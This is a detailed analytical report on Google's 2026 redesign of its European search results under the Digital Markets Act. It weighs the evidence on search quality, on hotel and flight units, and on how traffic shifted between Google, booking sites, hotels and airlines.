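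Reuters and Google describe the order of the two units differently. Reuters puts the suppliers below the comparison services, whereas Google's instructions for hotels allow the supplier unit to appear above or below, depending on the relevance and quality of the results. Reuters may have described the usual arrangement, or the example that Google gave it. It would take a large sample of searches to find out how often hotels come first.

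The supplier unit also has fewer functions than the old hotel unit. Skift, a travel news publication, reports that users can no longer filter by travel dates, check live prices or use tags such as "budget" and "boutique". The new unit differs greatly from the "equally formatted" units Google proposed in 2024 and from the February 2026 plan, which would have given suppliers real-time data.

The Commission's test of functions probably explains the difference. Google assembles the supplier unit itself from many competing hotels, so adding a calendar and live prices would make it closely resemble the comparison service that the Commission had just found unlawful. A list of hotels from Booking.com does not raise the same problem, because Booking.com makes the comparison. Google has in effect combined the two ways of complying that the Commission described, by giving rivals a prominent place and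 removing functions from the list it compiles itself.

The new layout removed a place on Google's results page where travellers could compare many hotels directly for particular dates. They can still search by date and see prices on a booking site or the hotel's own website.

### What the screenshots add

Search specialists began posting screenshots within hours, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) collected some of them. Lluc B. Penycate, who works on hotel search marketing, found that a module with several providers, including Expedia and Priceline, had replaced the hotel unit with its map and list. Penycate had also documented the first redesign, in a walkthrough featured in Search Engine Roundtable's *The New Google Hotel Results In EU With Digital Markets Act* (2024).

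Penycate wrote that these platforms appeared "alongside Google". It is unclear whether this means that Google has its own entry in the module. That reading would fit the February report, which mentioned both rival and Google results, but Google's instructions describe no such entry.

The second change Penycate noticed was that a module called "Hotel Sites" had replaced the "Places Sites" row. The old row listed booking and comparison sites, while the new module lists individual hotels with links to their official websites. The new module is very likely what Google calls the supplier unit.

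The next day, another specialist, Malte Landwehr, posted screenshots, one of which showed a hotel map that did not open Google Maps when he clicked on it. So a map could still appear for some searches, even though Penycate reported that the old unit had gone. Landwehr also found rows of hotels attached to the ordinary links of Tripadvisor and another comparison site, a format that dates from 2024. Google seems to have added the new units while keeping parts of the first redesign.

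The accounts also appear to conflict over prices. Penycate saw prices in the "Hotel Sites" module, whereas Foo reported that Google had removed real-time prices from the carousel of suppliers. They can both be right if the prices Penycate saw were not live. Google might, for instance, display a general "from" price from the hotel's website without checking what a room costs on the traveller's dates. Skift's report supports this explanation, since it describes the loss of live prices and date filters, not of all prices. This explanation is the most likely one, but it is unconfirmed because none of the accounts identifies the source of the prices in Penycate's screenshots.

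The traveller in Vienna now sees a live price for a room next weekend in the list from the booking site. The hotel's own entry may also show a price, but the traveller would have to visit the hotel's website to check whether it applies to those dates. These accounts deal with the free results and do not establish what happened to the row of paid hotel boxes that used to appear at the top of the page.

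### Flights, shopping, sports and other searches

Google's *Regional differences in Search experience*, a guide for website owners, lists the features available for each kind of search. The table below combines this list with Google's announcements about local businesses and vacation rentals.

| Type of search | What Google provides in the EEA |
| --- | --- |
| Hotels, flights, long-distance trains and buses, products | An aggregator unit, which a supplier unit may accompany |
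| Sports, translation, weather, finance | A carousel of links to outside sites |
| Jobs | A "Job sites" row and a shortcut button |
| Restaurants, beauty salons, attractions | Aggregator and supplier units planned, with no launch date |
| Vacation rentals | No Google unit; rows of listings attached to ordinary links remain possible |
| Games | No feature listed |

A flight search now works much like a hotel search. One unit shows a comparison site's offers and another shows the airlines. The comparison sites send Google live data through a direct connection. Landwehr's screenshots of flight results had sections for flights, airlines and "Flight sites", so at least one label from 2024 was still in use the day after the rollout.

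The changes to shopping results are less clear. Comparison sites and shops can appear in the two new units for free, and Landwehr also found a "Product sites" row. But the Commission's decision covered the row of paid product advertisements as well as the free listings, and neither Reuters nor Google's instructions for the new units describe any change to the advertisements. The Commission was still assessing Google's proposals for them in July, so the September redesign may not have covered the whole of Google's shopping service.

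For sports and translation searches, such as a search for a football score, Google can show a carousel of outside sites next to its own answer. Each tile links to its site. Google says its ranking algorithms order the sites on non-discriminatory principles. To qualify, a site must serve users in the EEA and be an authoritative source or a specialist in its field.

Google keeps its own panel alongside the carousel. A fan who wants only the score can still read it in the panel, but a traveller who wants a price for particular dates has to use a booking site's list or visit a hotel's website. The hotel remedy therefore goes much further than the sports one, although the Commission found a breach in both. The carousel may not be new. Search Engine Journal's *New Google Guide To Regional Search Features & Eligibility* notes that Google first published instructions for it on 8 September but gave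 no launch date.

The list of topics doesn't match the decision exactly either. Google offers the carousel for weather and finance, which are not among the nine services in the decision, but lists nothing for games, which the decision does cover. Google may have removed or otherwise changed its solitaire box, but its guide for website owners would not necessarily mention that.

Reuters and Google disagree most clearly about restaurants. Reuters includes them in the new carousel, and ShortTermRentalz, a trade publication for the rental industry, also reports that restaurant searches show separate units for comparison sites and suppliers. Google's guide does not list restaurants for either unit. Search Engine Journal's *Google Rolls Out Redesigned Search Results Across The EEA* pointed out this gap and a possible explanation. Google's page for business partners describes an update, with no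 date, that will use the same two units in searches for dining, services and things to do. Reuters may have described the whole plan when Google had launched only part of it. Someone looking for a restaurant in Lisbon on 8 September may therefore have seen a different layout from someone looking for a hotel there.

Google removed the box near the top of its results page in the EEA that showed vacation rentals with prices. PhocusWire, a travel technology publication, reports that Google told its partners of the removal by email and said it hoped to bring back some form of the box later. Owners' listings still appear on Google Maps and the Google Hotels website, but travellers have to go there to find them. Patrick Andrae, head of HomeToGo, a rental comparison site that competed with the box, welcomed the removal as "a silver lining for fair competition".

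### Where the new page applies

Google makes the new units available throughout the EEA, which includes Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein as well as the EU, although its senior vice-president Nick Fox said that the changes would not affect users "outside the EU". Rental Scale-Up's *DMA Fallout* (2026) reports that Google also withdrew the vacation rentals box throughout the EEA.

Whether the redesign applies depends on where the person is searching from. Someone in Oslo looking for a hotel in Lisbon sees the new layout, while someone in London looking for the same hotel does not. Hotels and booking sites based outside the EEA can take part if they serve users inside it.

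Google also has special features for Türkiye and South Africa, but these don't include the aggregator and supplier units. The guide now lists "Places Sites", the row Google introduced in Europe in 2024, only for Türkiye. Google has not said whether it retired the European version, though Penycate's screenshots suggest it did for hotel searches.

### Changes since September

There is no sign of another major redesign since 8 September. In mid-November 2026, Google's *Hotel Aggregator Platform Policies* still described the same hotel unit, including a "More on" button that leads to the booking site's highest-ranked ordinary link for the search. The policies also bar booking sites from submitting more than five pictures per hotel or any AI-generated images.

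This is evidence that the unit still existed, but it does not rule out smaller changes. Google could change how often the unit appears, or which booking site comes first, without rewriting its instructions. The hotel unit was also still in transition. Google was converting booking sites' old hotel lists to the new format and gave the sites until the end of 2026 to switch over completely.

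## Are European search results worse?

Some hotel searches in Europe now take more steps than they did before 8 September 2026, because Google removed tools that travellers could use on the results page. Whether people are worse off overall is much less certain. Google says users in its tests were dissatisfied, but it has not published the data, and there appears to be no independent study of the redesign's effect on users.

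### What Google said

No named person at Google has claimed a record fall in quality. Foo, reporting for Reuters, attributed the claim to the company without quotation marks. Schwartz put it in quotation marks and credited a "Google official", and The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* notes that this official was anonymous. The phrase "largest reduction in quality" may therefore be Reuters' paraphrase.

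Nick Fox, the Google senior vice-president responsible for search, made a weaker claim under his own name. He told Reuters that the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans", but did not mention a record. Three weeks later he went further, writing on LinkedIn that Europeans now had a search engine "significantly worse than anywhere else", as quoted in *Nick Fox From Google Feels Sad & Terrible For European Searchers* (Schwartz, 2026). He also said in an interview that degrading the product made him feel "terrible".

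These statements make different comparisons. The record claim is about the September redesign alone. Fox's post compares Europe with the rest of the world after "hundreds of changes", each small by his own account. Some of the losses predate the redesign, since Google removed clickable maps from desktop results in January 2024. Fox also objected to sharing search data with competitors, but that is a separate duty and does not affect whether someone can find a hotel.

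The September redesign could be Google's largest deliberate reduction in search quality and still be a small one, because Google has probably made few such reductions. Search companies usually change their results because they expect to improve them.

### The tests on European users

Google told Foo that it had tested the changes with millions of users in Europe. The company said the users were highly dissatisfied because they had to retype queries to find what they wanted.

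Google did not say how many users were dissatisfied, how much more often they retyped their searches, what they were searching for, or when and where it ran the tests. It also did not say which page it used for comparison. If it used the fuller page still shown outside Europe, the result would include losses that Europeans had already experienced in 2024. It is also unclear how Google identified dissatisfaction. It may have asked people, or it may have inferred it from the retyping, in which case the dissatisfaction and the retyping are the same finding.

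The size of the test does not make up for these gaps. Suppose a million people saw each version of the page, and 20% of those with the old version retyped a query. A rise to 20.2% with the new version would be statistically significant, even though it would mean only one more person retyping in every 500. Because a test this large can detect very small effects, we can't judge how much worse the new page was from the number of users.

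"Millions of users" may not mean millions of people. Google's *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025) describes an experiment in which the company removed news from some Europeans' search results. Google identified logged-out users by browser cookie, so it counted someone who logged in or out during the experiment as two users. It also checked its results using only cookies and accounts created before the experiment. Google could publish the same kind of detail about its tests of the new results page.

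The company released slightly more about a hotel test in 2024. In the summary that Schwartz quotes, people were "measurably less satisfied", took longer to find hotels, searched more often and gave up more often. Schwartz treats this as a test of the September changes, but it probably used the stripped-down page that Franck and Hartl came across in December 2024. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of removing nearly everything from the page than about the current European layout.

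### Four ways to measure a search, and what they miss

Google usually can't tell whether someone ended up with a good hotel, so it has to rely on indirect signs, each of which has a weakness here.

A second query soon after the first often means the first one failed. Suppose the traveller in Vienna types "hotel in Lisbon", can't find the calendar, and then types "hotel in Lisbon 12 December". On the old page, the traveller could have chosen the date with a few clicks and no new query, so the retyping reflects a real loss. But the traveller might instead type "Expedia Lisbon" after noticing Expedia in the new unit. Google would count that as a repeat query too, although lawmakers wanted the DMA to bring rivals this kind of attention. The count also leaves out any extra searching the traveller does later on Booking.com.

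Abandoned searches, which end without a click, can be failures, but a fan who reads a football score on the results page and leaves has found what they wanted. A traveller could sometimes find a hotel's price for a particular night on the old page too. If they now have to open the hotel's website, Google will record fewer abandoned searches even though the task has become harder.

The time it takes to reach a useful result is closer to what people care about, but Google may see only the part of the search that happens on its own pages. A longer search is also not always worse, since someone who spends five extra minutes comparing Booking.com with Expedia may find a cheaper room.

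Search companies also pay trained people to rate results. Raters can compare two pages side by side, but they are not spending their own money on a trip. If they grade only how relevant the listed hotels are, their ratings won't reflect the removal of a calendar.

Schwartz finds it funny that Google treats extra searches as a sign of poor quality here, because Google's AI answers also lead people to search more. Google could reply that people ask its AI more questions out of interest but retype hotel searches out of frustration. That may be true, but a count of searches does not show why people made them.

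People may struggle with a page simply because it is new, which makes all of these measures harder to interpret. Google's earlier changes provide evidence of this. Pape and Rossi (2026), in *Is Competition Only One Click Away?*, studied the removal of clickable maps in January 2024. Google had left a "directions" button on the page, and traffic to the version of Google Maps it opened rose in the first months. About a year later, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

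*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which Google users were paid to try Bing. They came to think better of Bing's quality, and many preferred to keep using it. People may likewise get used to a new results page, so a short test could exaggerate the lasting harm. Google has not said how long its tests ran or whether people retyped searches less often as they got used to the layout.

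### What the old page made easier

The best argument that quality fell, which doesn't depend on Google's tests, is that comparing hotels now takes more steps. The old hotel unit had a map, filters and live prices. Now a traveller who wants to compare prices from Booking.com, Expedia and the hotel itself has to switch between lists and then visit the hotel's website. Even people who distrust Google may have found the old tools useful.

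The prices in booking sites' lists may also be harder to compare than they look. The Next Web describes a notice on earlier booking units in the EU that the booking partner had customised the price using factors such as device type. Two people could therefore see different prices for the same room. It is unclear whether this applies to the new units.

The best independent evidence that people miss such tools comes from Pape and Rossi, who compared 25 EU countries with 27 countries outside the EU, using estimates of searches and website visits from January 2023 to December 2024. After Google removed clickable maps from its desktop results, searches for "maps" and "Google Maps" rose by more than 21% in the EU relative to the other countries. Visits to Google Maps from desktop search results rose by about 40%, while total desktop visits did not change significantly.

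People went back to Google Maps even though it took more steps to reach. Pape and Rossi found no robust increase in the use of rival map services. In France, where Mappy had been a more popular search term than Google Maps, searches for Mappy even declined slightly. In *Is Competition Really Only One Click Away?*, a Platform Papers summary of the study, Pape and Rossi explain that users accepted a little extra effort to keep a service they trusted. For these users, the change seems to have added work without leading them to anything they liked better.

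Once people reached Google Maps, their visits were about 5% shorter, and the share who left within ten seconds rose by 16%. This may reflect a worse experience. For instance, the "directions" button gave people a route from their current location even if they only wanted to look around the map. But Pape and Rossi also suggest other explanations, such as a different mix of users or a period of adjustment.

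In a field experiment reported in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid Amazon's own brands from shoppers. Shoppers chose similar products with no extra search effort, but the researchers estimated that removing the brands reduced consumer welfare by 5.5%. That figure does not carry over to Google, because hiding products is different from removing a calendar. But the study suggests that a test that found no increase in retyping would not rule out harm.

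### Choice and price are part of quality

A results page can be less convenient and still help people find a better offer. Pape and Rossi cite an experiment by Kim and Luca (2019) in which users preferred Google results with reviews from several platforms to results with only Google's reviews. On the day of the July decision, BEUC, the European consumer organisation, said that Google's conduct had "likely reduced choice for consumers" (BEUC's *European Commission is right to prevent Google’s anti-steering and self-preferencing practices* (2026)). BEUC did not measure this effect, and its statement came before the redesign.

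Google removed its flight unit from European results in 2024. In *The Impact of the Digital Markets Act on Google Flights*, Pape, Do Vale and colleagues (2026) compared the EU with other European countries before and after the removal. They estimated that visits to Google Flights fell by 30% and unique visitors by 42%, but searches for "google flights" did not increase. They concluded that the service had been popular because of its place on the results page. Some travellers may not have known what the unit was called, but people made less effort to get it back than they did with Maps.

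Hotels are probably more like flights than maps in this respect, because Booking.com and Expedia are well-known alternatives that offer much the same service. If so, travellers may get used to the new hotel page fairly quickly.

People may also care more about what a unit looks like than about who runs it. In *Remedies for Self-Preferencing*, Hyman, Rahmati and Franklyn (2026) showed people simulated results pages for product searches. About 23% clicked on a unit with pictures and prices when it was labelled "Google Shopping", and 21% when it was labelled "Netcompare", an invented name. When the page had only plain links, fewer than 4% clicked on the shopping link of either Google or a rival.

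The researchers conclude that appearance matters and labels do not, but one of their results suggests that a strong brand also helps. When Google and Amazon shared the unit, Amazon got more clicks whichever side it was on. Both findings suggest that travellers would readily use an illustrated list from Booking.com. But the simulation recorded only first clicks, not whether people were happy with what they found. Fairsearch, a lobbying group formed by Google's competitors, paid for part of the research.

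The evidence on prices is weaker. *Who benefits from Google's SERP?* (Calzada, Duch-Brown and colleagues, 2026) examines air fares between the EU and Britain from March 2023 to March 2025, before and after the March 2024 redesign. It treats flights leaving the EU as affected by the redesign and flights leaving Britain as the comparison group. After the redesign, fares posted a week before departure fell by about 3% relative to the comparison group. Fares posted a month ahead and average fares weighted by bookings did not change detectably.

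The study presents this result cautiously because fares are very seasonal and most of the routes were holiday routes between Britain and Spain. Another problem is that many passengers flying from Spain to Britain are returning from a holiday and probably booked in Britain, where Google had not changed the page. One author works at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The study is therefore poor evidence that the DMA made flights cheaper, but it also doesn't support the claim in Google's 2025 submission that its DMA changes were raising prices for consumers.

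### Did Google remove more than it had to?

Google both designed the new page and declared it worse, so its motives are open to question. The Next Web comes close to accusing it of malicious compliance, which means obeying an order in a way that makes the order look bad. It says a company that dislikes a remedy can implement it "joylessly" and has an incentive to complain loudly. Outsiders cannot observe Google's motives, but they can compare what it removed with what the decision required.

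In principle, the decision allowed Google to keep these features if it gave rivals equal prominence. Google's February 2026 plan included real-time data for hotels, so the company seems to have thought a richer list was possible.

Google had made a similar choice about maps in 2024, when it removed the links to Google Maps from desktop results. Pape and Rossi note that it could instead have displayed other map services next to its own or let users pick their preferred one. Maps on phones generally remained clickable throughout that year.

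Vacation rentals are the clearest case where users lost something and gained nothing comparable. Google removed its vacation rental box and, as Rental Scale-Up points out, documented no replacement, so rental comparison sites did not get their own unit either.

Google responded that it had spent years looking for a better solution. In its 2025 submission, it complained that regulators' demands kept changing, often because of "unverified and abstract feedback" from interested companies. It also said the changes made results harder to use in order to "subsidize artificially" a small group of businesses. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because Google faced a deadline and possible penalties, and removing the calendar and live prices was safer than keeping a list that resembled the unlawful one.

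The rest of the redesign does not look intended to annoy as many people as possible. Google kept its own sports panel, even though removing football scores would have been an obvious way to make Europeans blame the EU for a worse search engine. According to PPC Land, Alphabet had already suggested removing some designs in June 2024, so it did not come up with this approach in response to the fine. It also cannot say that the idea came only from the Commission.

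Still, Google had little reason to fear that a worse page would drive users away. Pape and Rossi found no significant change in traffic to google.com after the 2024 changes.

Google chose a plainer page than the decision required, so it is responsible for some of the lost convenience, but on balance the evidence does not support a charge of malicious compliance. Google's discussions with the Commission about live prices would be better evidence of its motives, but neither side has published them. If officials told Google that hotels could keep live prices, the removal would be hard to defend, but if they objected, Google's explanation would be much more convincing.

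### Surveys, experiments and market share

The main survey evidence also comes from Google's side of the debate and predates the redesign. In its 2025 submission, Google cited what it called an industry survey of 5,000 European consumers by the consultancy Nextrade. Six in ten said they had to search longer than before the DMA. About a third said search results had become less relevant, and 35% said the quality of map services had declined. Among people who travelled at least once a month, 42% found results for flights and hotels less helpful.

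These answers fit Google's account, but they are weak evidence about what caused the decline. People had to remember what searching was like more than a year earlier, and the web had changed in other ways since then. Nextrade could have tested whether the DMA was the cause by asking the same questions in Britain, where it does not apply, but Google's summary gives only European figures. It also leaves out how many people thought their results had improved.

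Experiments would be more reliable, and researchers can run them without Google's permission. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes a browser extension that rearranged its users' Google and Bing results, including shopping boxes. The researchers measured the effect on clicks but not on satisfaction.

Agarwal and Sen (2026) used a similar extension in the United States to hide AI Overviews, Google's AI-written summaries, from randomly chosen people. The final sample had 1,065 participants, according to PPC Land's *AI Overviews cut publisher clicks*. The two main groups made 68,089 different searches. When a search would have shown a summary, hiding it raised clicks on ordinary links from 0.37 to 0.62 per search. So removing one of Google's units can greatly change where people go, though clicks alone don't show whether they are better off.

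None of these experiments tested the September redesign. A useful test would restore the old hotel unit for half of a group of European volunteers and ask everyone to find a room for particular dates. Researchers could compare how long people took, what price they found and how satisfied they were. They could repeat the test a few months later to allow for habit.

Market share is easier to track than the quality of results, but it would not show whether results are worse. In July 2026, before the redesign, the University of Antwerp estimated Google's share at roughly 90%, and no figure appears to have been published for the months since September. The same analysis found that DMA remedies had moved about six million EU users to Firefox but left Google's share at about that level, according to PPC Land's *EU forces 90% dominant Google to share its search data*.

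Even if the share stayed at 90%, users might be unhappy with the new page. When Allcott and colleagues made Bing the default search engine for a group of Google users, many did not switch back, apparently because they were not paying attention to the choice. People can therefore stay with a search engine without preferring it, especially if they have never tried another.

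## Who gains and who loses traffic?

A traveller in Vienna who is looking for a hotel in Lisbon and no longer uses Google's hotel unit has to click on either an intermediary such as Booking.com or the hotel's own site. The dispute therefore involves Google, intermediaries and hotels, and a change that weakens Google's unit can help Booking.com while hurting the hotel.

Google's unit competed with Booking.com, but it often helped hotels. Franck and Hartl explain that a hotel's place on Google's map depended partly on unpaid ranking, so a hotel could get visitors to its own website without paying. Hotels could also pay for more visibility through Google Hotel Ads, which seems to have cost much less per booking than an intermediary's commission. Price-comparison sites such as Trivago similarly send travellers to a booking site or to the hotel itself, so a click that moves from Google to Trivago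 may still end in a direct booking.

Almost all the available figures describe the first redesign, of early 2024, and most come from companies with an interest in the answer.

### Where the 30% comes from

According to Foo, Google said in September 2026 that its past DMA changes had cut free, direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30%.

The number seems to come from Mirai, a Spanish company that runs websites, marketing and direct sales for more than 3,700 hotels, mostly in Europe. In its *Open Letter on the DMA Changes Impact to the Hotel Industry*, dated 29 February 2024, Mirai told the EU's internal market commissioner that clicks going directly to hotels had fallen by over 17% in January and over 30% in February. It did not say what it was comparing those months with.

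Five weeks later, Google's *New competition rules come with trade-offs* reported that hotels were "concerned that direct booking clicks are down as much as 30%". Google named no source, so the link to Mirai is inferred from the matching number, subject and timing. Mirai also says it had been working directly with Google on the DMA since 2022.

That spring, Mirai published a more detailed analysis, Javier Delgado's *DMA implementation sinks 30% of clicks and bookings on Google Hotel Ads*. It compared clicks for 3,450 hotels in markets where the DMA applies and markets where it doesn't, from 1 January to 22 April 2024. Clicks were down 30% in the DMA markets relative to the others, and direct bookings were down by as much as 36%. The baseline was short, because only the first 18 days of that period came before Google began its changes.

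His colleague Pablo Delgado reported in *Who are the winners and losers of Google's implementation of the DMA?* that clicks and bookings from Google Hotels had been growing by an average of 14%, both inside and outside the EU. After the redesign, they fell by up to 17% in the EU. The difference is 31 percentage points, which is probably what Mirai meant by 30%. For example, a hotel with 100 clicks before the redesign would have had 114 on the old trend. If it got 83 instead, its clicks fell by 17% and were 27% below the trend.

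Google has since applied the figure to more and more businesses:

| Date | Source | What was down by 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | Mirai | Clicks going directly to hotels ("over 30%") |
| April 2024 | Google | Hotels' direct booking clicks ("as much as") |
| Spring 2024 | Javier Delgado | Google Hotel Ads clicks for 3,450 hotels, relative to markets outside the DMA |
| November 2024 | Bethell | Free direct booking clicks for airlines, hotel operators and small retailers ("as much as") |
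| September 2025 | Google | Online traffic of hotels, travel services and restaurants ("up to") |
| September 2026 | Google, reported by Foo | Free direct booking traffic to European businesses |

The later versions of the claim do not appear to rest on a new measurement. Google's 2025 submission supports the claim with a link to Google's own post of April 2024. Mirai's data cover no airlines, restaurants or shops. The word "free" is also doubtful, because Mirai described the clicks in its data as coming from Google Hotel Ads, a product that hotels pay for.

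Others have repeated the 30% figure, which can make it look better supported than it is. Triptease, a hotel-technology firm, quoted it from Google's blog. Franck and Hartl mention that Christopher Yoo, a law professor, told a 2024 symposium in Seoul that traffic to hotel sites had fallen by 30% and gone to booking sites instead. But Hospitality Net's *The EU Digital Markets Act (DMA) is changing Google Search*, a separate industry analysis, also found that unpaid traffic to hotel websites fell sharply after January 2024, along with the booking revenue from it, while paid traffic surged.

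### How much of the loss hotels recovered

The 30% loss was for one route to a hotel's website. When Mirai later looked at the other routes, it found a much smaller loss. In *DMA impact on hotels* (October 2024), Pablo Delgado compared the eight months before and after the redesign for more than 3,000 properties. He used Google Analytics, which can divide the credit for a booking among the links and advertisements a customer clicked.

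Google Hotels' share of direct bookings in the EU fell from 13.4% to 8.9%, a loss of 4.5 percentage points. Hotels recovered 2.0 points through ordinary Google results, 1.5 through paid traffic (mostly Google's text ads) and 0.2 through other comparison sites such as Trivago and Tripadvisor. Mirai presents the remaining 0.8 points as the net loss of direct bookings.

Even this smaller figure is open to doubt. Shares of direct bookings always add up to 100%, so if Google and the comparison sites lost 0.8 points, other routes to the hotel's website must have gained them, perhaps because more people typed in its address. The total number of direct bookings could have risen or fallen. Mirai would have needed data on bookings made through Booking.com to measure how many moved there, and a hotel's own web statistics do not contain it.

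Mirai's Pablo Delgado wrote in his earlier article that the company had no data on where most of the missing bookings went, and that he did not expect hotels to have lost any bookings overall. He guessed that between 0.5% and 1% of direct bookings had moved to intermediaries. Franck and Hartl, who have no stake in the matter, concluded that a shift towards booking sites was plausible but they could not assess its size. They also warned that hotels and booking sites were changing their own marketing at the same time.

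Google may also gain, since it earns money when hotels that lose free visitors buy advertisements to replace them. Mirai's 1.5 points of extra paid traffic and the surge that Hospitality Net reported both fit this explanation. But paid traffic also grew by 20% in Mirai's non-European markets, so the DMA cannot be the only cause.

### What one lost direct booking costs

Google objected to the 2024 changes partly because, it said, hotels now had to reach customers through intermediaries that "typically charge large commissions". Neither Google nor Mirai gave a commission rate, so the following illustration assumes 15%.

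If a hotel pays 15% commission, it loses €30 when a guest books a €200 room through an intermediary instead of the hotel's own website. Each percentage point of commission changes this loss by €2. If the hotel would have spent €12 on Google advertising to win the same guest directly, its net loss is €18.

The effect on a hotel's whole business depends on how many guests switch from booking directly to using an intermediary. For example, a hotel with 1,000 direct bookings at €200 each earns €200,000 from them. If 0.8% of those bookings moved to an intermediary, the hotel would pay €240 in commission, or 0.12% of that revenue. Google Hotels supplied about 134 of every 1,000 direct bookings in Mirai's sample. If the hotel lost 30% of those and all the guests used an intermediary instead, about 40 bookings would move and the commission would be €1,200, or 0.6% of the revenue. A small hotel would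 notice that expense, but it is far less than losing 30% of its business.

### The test of November 2024

Google has better data than Mirai because it can see which links people click on its results page. It published a little of this data after an experiment in late 2024.

On 26 November, Bethell announced a short test for users in Germany, Belgium and Estonia. Google would replace the hotel map and the results below it with a plain list of links to individual websites. He said that some comparison sites were demanding a ban on anything more sophisticated than such links, and that Google needed to know how this would affect users and traffic.

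The results appeared sixteen days later, so the test was brief. Bethell (2024) reported in *Sharing data on our DMA hotels test* that total traffic to hotels and intermediaries fell. Hotels lost more than 10%, while traffic to intermediaries "largely stayed flat". He said the loss affected hundreds of thousands of European hotels, and that Google had stopped the test because of the harm. He did not publish the number of users or searches, the exact dates, or the size of the comparison group, if there was one.

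The result for hotels is plausible, because they lost a map that displayed them by name, and an individual hotel is unlikely to rank above Booking.com in a plain list of links. The result for intermediaries doesn't fit the idea that every click a hotel loses goes to a booking site. Javier Delgado had called that idea the most plausible explanation of Mirai's figures, arguing that demand is a "zero-sum game". In Google's test, some clicks seem to have disappeared. People may have given up, or they may have gone straight to Booking.com without clicking a link on Google, a visit Google would not have counted.

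The plain test page that Franck and Hartl came across lacked both Google's own unit and the row of boxes for booking and comparison sites. Intermediaries therefore kept their traffic even though they lost this free space. Like the test's findings on users, the traffic results are weak evidence about the September 2026 page, which gives rivals a prominent unit.

Rivals' response to these results is hard to trace. PPC Land reports that a coalition of comparison sites objected in December 2024 to the changes Google had made since its designation, but not whether the coalition discussed the test. Hotels had reason to welcome the findings, since Bethell cited the German Hotel Association as one of the groups worried about losing hotel features.

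### The €114 billion estimate

Google's 2025 submission also cited a "recent empirical study" that put the cost of the DMA to European businesses at up to €114 billion in revenue. CCIA, a lobby group for technology companies, attributes the study to Cennamo, Kretschmer, Constantiou and Garcès in its response to the Commission's consultation (CCIA, 2025). The four presented it at a CCIA conference in Brussels on 12 June 2025.

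The estimate is a yearly figure for the whole DMA, which also restricts how platforms combine personal data, run app stores and treat sellers. CCIA's *EU Regulators Must Address DMA's Wider Economic Impact* (2025) equates it with up to 0.64% of turnover in the sectors studied. That implies total turnover of almost €18 trillion, so the sectors extend far beyond travel. Google gives very wide ranges for the losses, from €1 billion to €14 billion in accommodation and from €4.4 billion to €59 billion in retail.

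CCIA's *Is the Digital Markets Act Limiting European Businesses' Potential?* (2025) reports that Carmelo Cennamo described the study's method at the conference. The study assumes that businesses lose money under the DMA because they become less visible in search and advertising, their advertisements are less well targeted, the platform's tools work less well together, and customers trust fragmented reviews less. In retail, for example, it estimates that online sales could fall by about 2% because stricter consent rules reduce clicks on targeted advertisements. The study calculates possible losses if each step holds and does not count sales that businesses actually lost.

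Another problem is that CCIA dates the losses from May 2023, ten months before Google's duties took effect. It is also unclear how the total counts revenue that moves from one European business to another. Cennamo himself said the study "isn't evidence against regulations" and was meant to clarify trade-offs between groups of users.

Sanjay Vakil of the company DirectBooker gives a much lower estimate, which covers only hotels. In *Sanjay Vakil response*, a submission published by the UK government, he puts the loss to EU hotels at €400 million to €800 million a year, below the study's range for accommodation. He cites Mirai's article and Google's blog post, so his estimate is not independent of the 30% figure.

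The €114 billion figure is of little use for judging the search redesign, because nobody has published how much of it comes from search results and the study predates the September 2026 layout by more than a year.

### The case of the comparison sites and travel platforms

Vertical search services have the opposite complaint. They believe Google diverted the traffic that its units sent to hotels or shops by giving itself the best place on the page. In the consultation for the European Commission's 2026 review, many warned of irreversible damage to the market. Some also wanted the self-preferencing ban to apply fully to paid units, because Google could otherwise move its favoured services into advertising space.

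Franck and Hartl's best argument is about the long term. Google's hotel service puts useful pressure on Booking.com today, they point out, but Google could use its position in search to take over hotel comparison as well. Hotels would then depend on Google alone. On this view, the DMA accepts a temporary gain for booking sites in order to keep Google's competitors in business.

However, the gains are unlikely to be spread evenly. In a survey of 2,713 hotels in 28 countries by HOTREC, the European hospitality federation, Booking Holdings and Expedia Group accounted for more than 85% of bookings made through online travel agencies (Hospitality Tribune, *HOTREC study finds Booking Holdings and Expedia Group capture 85%*, 2026). HOTREC represents hotels that are customers of both companies and is in dispute with them, but the concentration is not surprising. The two groups also own some well-known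 comparison sites, including Trivago (Expedia) and Kayak (Booking).

The 2024 redesign seems to have had mixed effects on smaller comparison sites. In the 120 days after it began, Trivago's share of direct bookings at Mirai's EU hotels rose by 36% and Tripadvisor's by 6%. Together they made up about a quarter of what Google Hotels lost. But both sites buy advertisements inside Google Hotels, so they lose some visitors when fewer people use it.

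### The case of the hotels

Hotels say they depend on two gatekeepers, Google and Booking.com. Timothée Giard of the European Hotel Forum, an industry association, told the CCIA conference that fewer visits to hotels' own websites meant more commissions and possibly more spending on advertising. He wanted the Commission to consider "short-term immediate quantified harm" as well as long-term benefits. In the Commission's consultation, small hospitality businesses reported declines of 20% to 30% in web traffic or direct sales. The Commission's staff repeated these figures without checking them against other data.

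This complaint is more serious than an ordinary dispute over commissions because the DMA also aims to help hotels sell directly. Booking.com became a gatekeeper in May 2024. Gatekeepers may not stop hotels from offering lower prices on their own websites, and Booking.com removed the clauses that did this from its EU contracts on 1 July 2024. But lower prices there are of little use if travellers don't find those websites. Franck and Hartl argue that Google's 2024 changes probably strengthened Booking.com's position, contrary to the law's purpose.

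They don't conclude that the Commission should be lenient with Google, but they doubt it could order Google to adopt a particular layout to protect hotels. They would instead use competition law and other regulation against the booking sites' power.

### The case of the airlines and railways

Airlines report the same shift. Sebastian Loerke of Airlines for Europe, whose members carry 80% of passengers flying in Europe, told the conference that traffic to airlines' own channels had fallen by 10% to 20% in 15 months, while traffic to intermediaries had grown. He gave no breakdown by airline and did not explain how the association had separated the DMA's effect from other causes.

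Loerke also said that around 80% fewer visitors to airlines' websites booked a flight. This figure is very unlikely to apply to all visitors because, combined with the fall in traffic, it would mean that airlines were selling only about a sixth as many tickets on their websites as before. He may have meant a smaller group, such as people who arrived from a particular part of Google's results.

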